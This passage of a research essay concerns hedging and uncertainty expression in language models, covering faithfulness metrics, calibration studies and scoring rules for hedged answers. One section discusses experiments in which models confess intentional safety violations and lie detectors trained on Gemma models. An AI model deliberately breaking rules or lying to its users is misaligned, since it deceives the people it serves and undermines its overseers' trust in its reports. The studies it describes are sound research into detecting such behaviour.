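A model can hedge without detecting whether 1961 is one of the 60 right answers or one of the 40 wrong ones. It only has to detect that it would often give a different year. Yona and colleagues argue that training could in principle teach a model to report this, because it is a fact about the model itself.

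They also argue that hedging removes the trade-off between avoiding errors and giving useful answers. In signal detection terms, hedging lets the reader set the threshold for accepting an answer but leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so a reader who wants few errors must still disregard many right answers. But the reader is better placed than the model to set that threshold according to the stakes, and can check a suggested date more easily than find one after being told "I don't know".

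### What hedging leaves unsolved

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful calibration, which compares a model's wording with its internal confidence, from factual calibration, which compares that confidence with accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong year in all ten attempts, the faithful wording is to state that year without hedging. Suppose only 80% of the answers a model repeats in every attempt are right. Faithful wording would convey near-certainty in all of them, so readers would trust the wrong 20% too much.

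A model that hedges uniformly, adding "I might be mistaken" to every answer, makes no confident errors, but its hedges don't help readers find the wrong answers. To discourage this, Yona and colleagues average faithfulness evenly over all levels of internal confidence. By their formula, a model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, but one that always conveys 50% confidence would score 0.75, because its wording would be only 25 percentage points from its internal confidence on average. They state, however, that any wording unrelated to a model's confidence scores 0.5. An AUC for the wording would show uniform hedging more clearly, since it would be 0.5.

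By default, models' wording also reflects their confidence poorly. On a refined version of the faithfulness score, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts meant to encourage faithful hedging. Their training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, so small models can learn to hedge faithfully. The trained models stated their confidence as numbers, which a separate model had to turn into hedges, but scores stayed above 0.8 after this step.

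*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own answers, with hedges added to match its uncertainty. The method is meant to change only the wording of the answers, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 38%, while Llama's stayed at 31%.

A model's hedges could still be informative if it used them in its own consistent way, for instance if "perhaps" always meant 80%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. The paper calculated a model's average internal confidence for each hedge, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 percentage points on the same dataset and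 by 26 on different ones.

The order of the hedges, from most to least confident, seemed more stable, but much of this stability came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. At present, readers can probably learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it chooses.

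Hedging also fails if readers ignore it. Someone who copies "1961" into a form and drops "I think" is no better off than if the model had answered without hedging, whereas "I don't know" would have left the form blank. The faithfulness score can't detect this because it uses a language model in place of a human reader. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that users would have to learn to expect and interpret hedges.

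### Models that confess violations but not hallucinations

In a confession experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), models learned to report intentional safety violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues cite this result and infer that the two failures differ in kind. A model that breaks a rule on purpose has information about the violation to report, but it may have no information about a factual error it makes.

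Researchers who believe that models represent the truth can instead conclude that the training failed to reach information the models had. The lie-detector study shows that such failures occur. After fine-tuning, Gemma 3 models recognised the kinds of lie they had trained on with an AUC of 0.95, but other kinds with only 0.70–0.75. Training on any one kind worked well for that kind, so the poor transfer doesn't show that the models lacked usable information about the others. But the detectors may have learned surface features of each setting, so their success doesn't show awareness of lying either.

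The confession result therefore doesn't establish that hallucinations leave no internal trace. Unconfessed errors that leave no trace are honest mistakes, but any that do leave one belong with the doubtful answers stated without hedging. Faithful uncertainty could work for both kinds of error when the answers vary, because a model can report that it might answer differently without knowing that its current answer is false.

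### How to grade a hedged answer

Grading answers as right, wrong or abstained does not reward hedging. Under Wei and colleagues' rules for SimpleQA, a hedged right answer is correct as long as it contains nothing false, and a hedged wrong answer is incorrect. Making an answer vaguer can improve its grade, even though expressing doubt does not. For example, if the reference answer is 120k, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues allow a reply to mention several possible answers if it commits to one, and count it as not attempted if it doesn't.

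Excusing all hedged errors would be worse, because a model could then hedge every answer. A better method would grade the answer ignoring any hedges, and separately estimate the confidence s that the wording conveys. It could then apply the rule that Damani and colleagues use for numerical confidence, in which a right answer scores 1 − (1 − s)², a wrong answer scores −s² and an abstention scores 0.

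This rule can also be interpreted as an average over readers with different stakes. Suppose each reader has a threshold t and relies on an answer only if s exceeds t, gaining 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gain is s − s²/2 for a right answer and −s²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these averages gives the scores above.

If the model has a 60% chance of being right about the architect's birth year, its expected score is 0.24 for the bluff, 0.36 for the hedge and 0 for abstaining. The rule also rewards a model for distinguishing the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In the opening example, models A and B both know 40 of the 100 answers, but 35 of the answers B knows are to the 50 questions it chooses to answer.

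| Model and wording | Score per question |
|---|---|
| A states every answer as certain | −0.20 |
| A conveys 40% confidence in every answer | 0.16 |
| B states 50 answers as certain and abstains on 50 | 0.20 |
| B conveys 70% confidence in 50 answers and 10% in the other 50 | 0.25 |

Under this rule, an accurately hedged answer never scores below an abstention, so a model should offer even a blind guess at a birthday if it labels the guess properly. If the rule also deducted 0.04 points per answer to account for readers' time, a model should answer only when its chance of being right was above 20%, and B should withhold its 50 weak answers. Hedging can therefore replace abstention when an answer has a moderate chance of being right, but not when that chance is too low to justify the time spent reading it.

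The main difficulty is estimating s, because people interpret the same hedge differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each hedge by a range of perceived confidence, but its estimates come from language models. A benchmark would need either to check such estimates with the people who will read the answers or to ask models to state their confidence as a number.

Benchmarks should also keep hedged answers separate from abstentions. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty as its own category, but that category includes both "I don't know" and "I'm not sure but maybe", and only the second offers an answer to grade. If a benchmark recorded how strongly each answer was hedged, researchers could use the hedges as confidence ratings to plot an ROC curve from a single run. They would need the forced run only for questions where the model still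 abstained.
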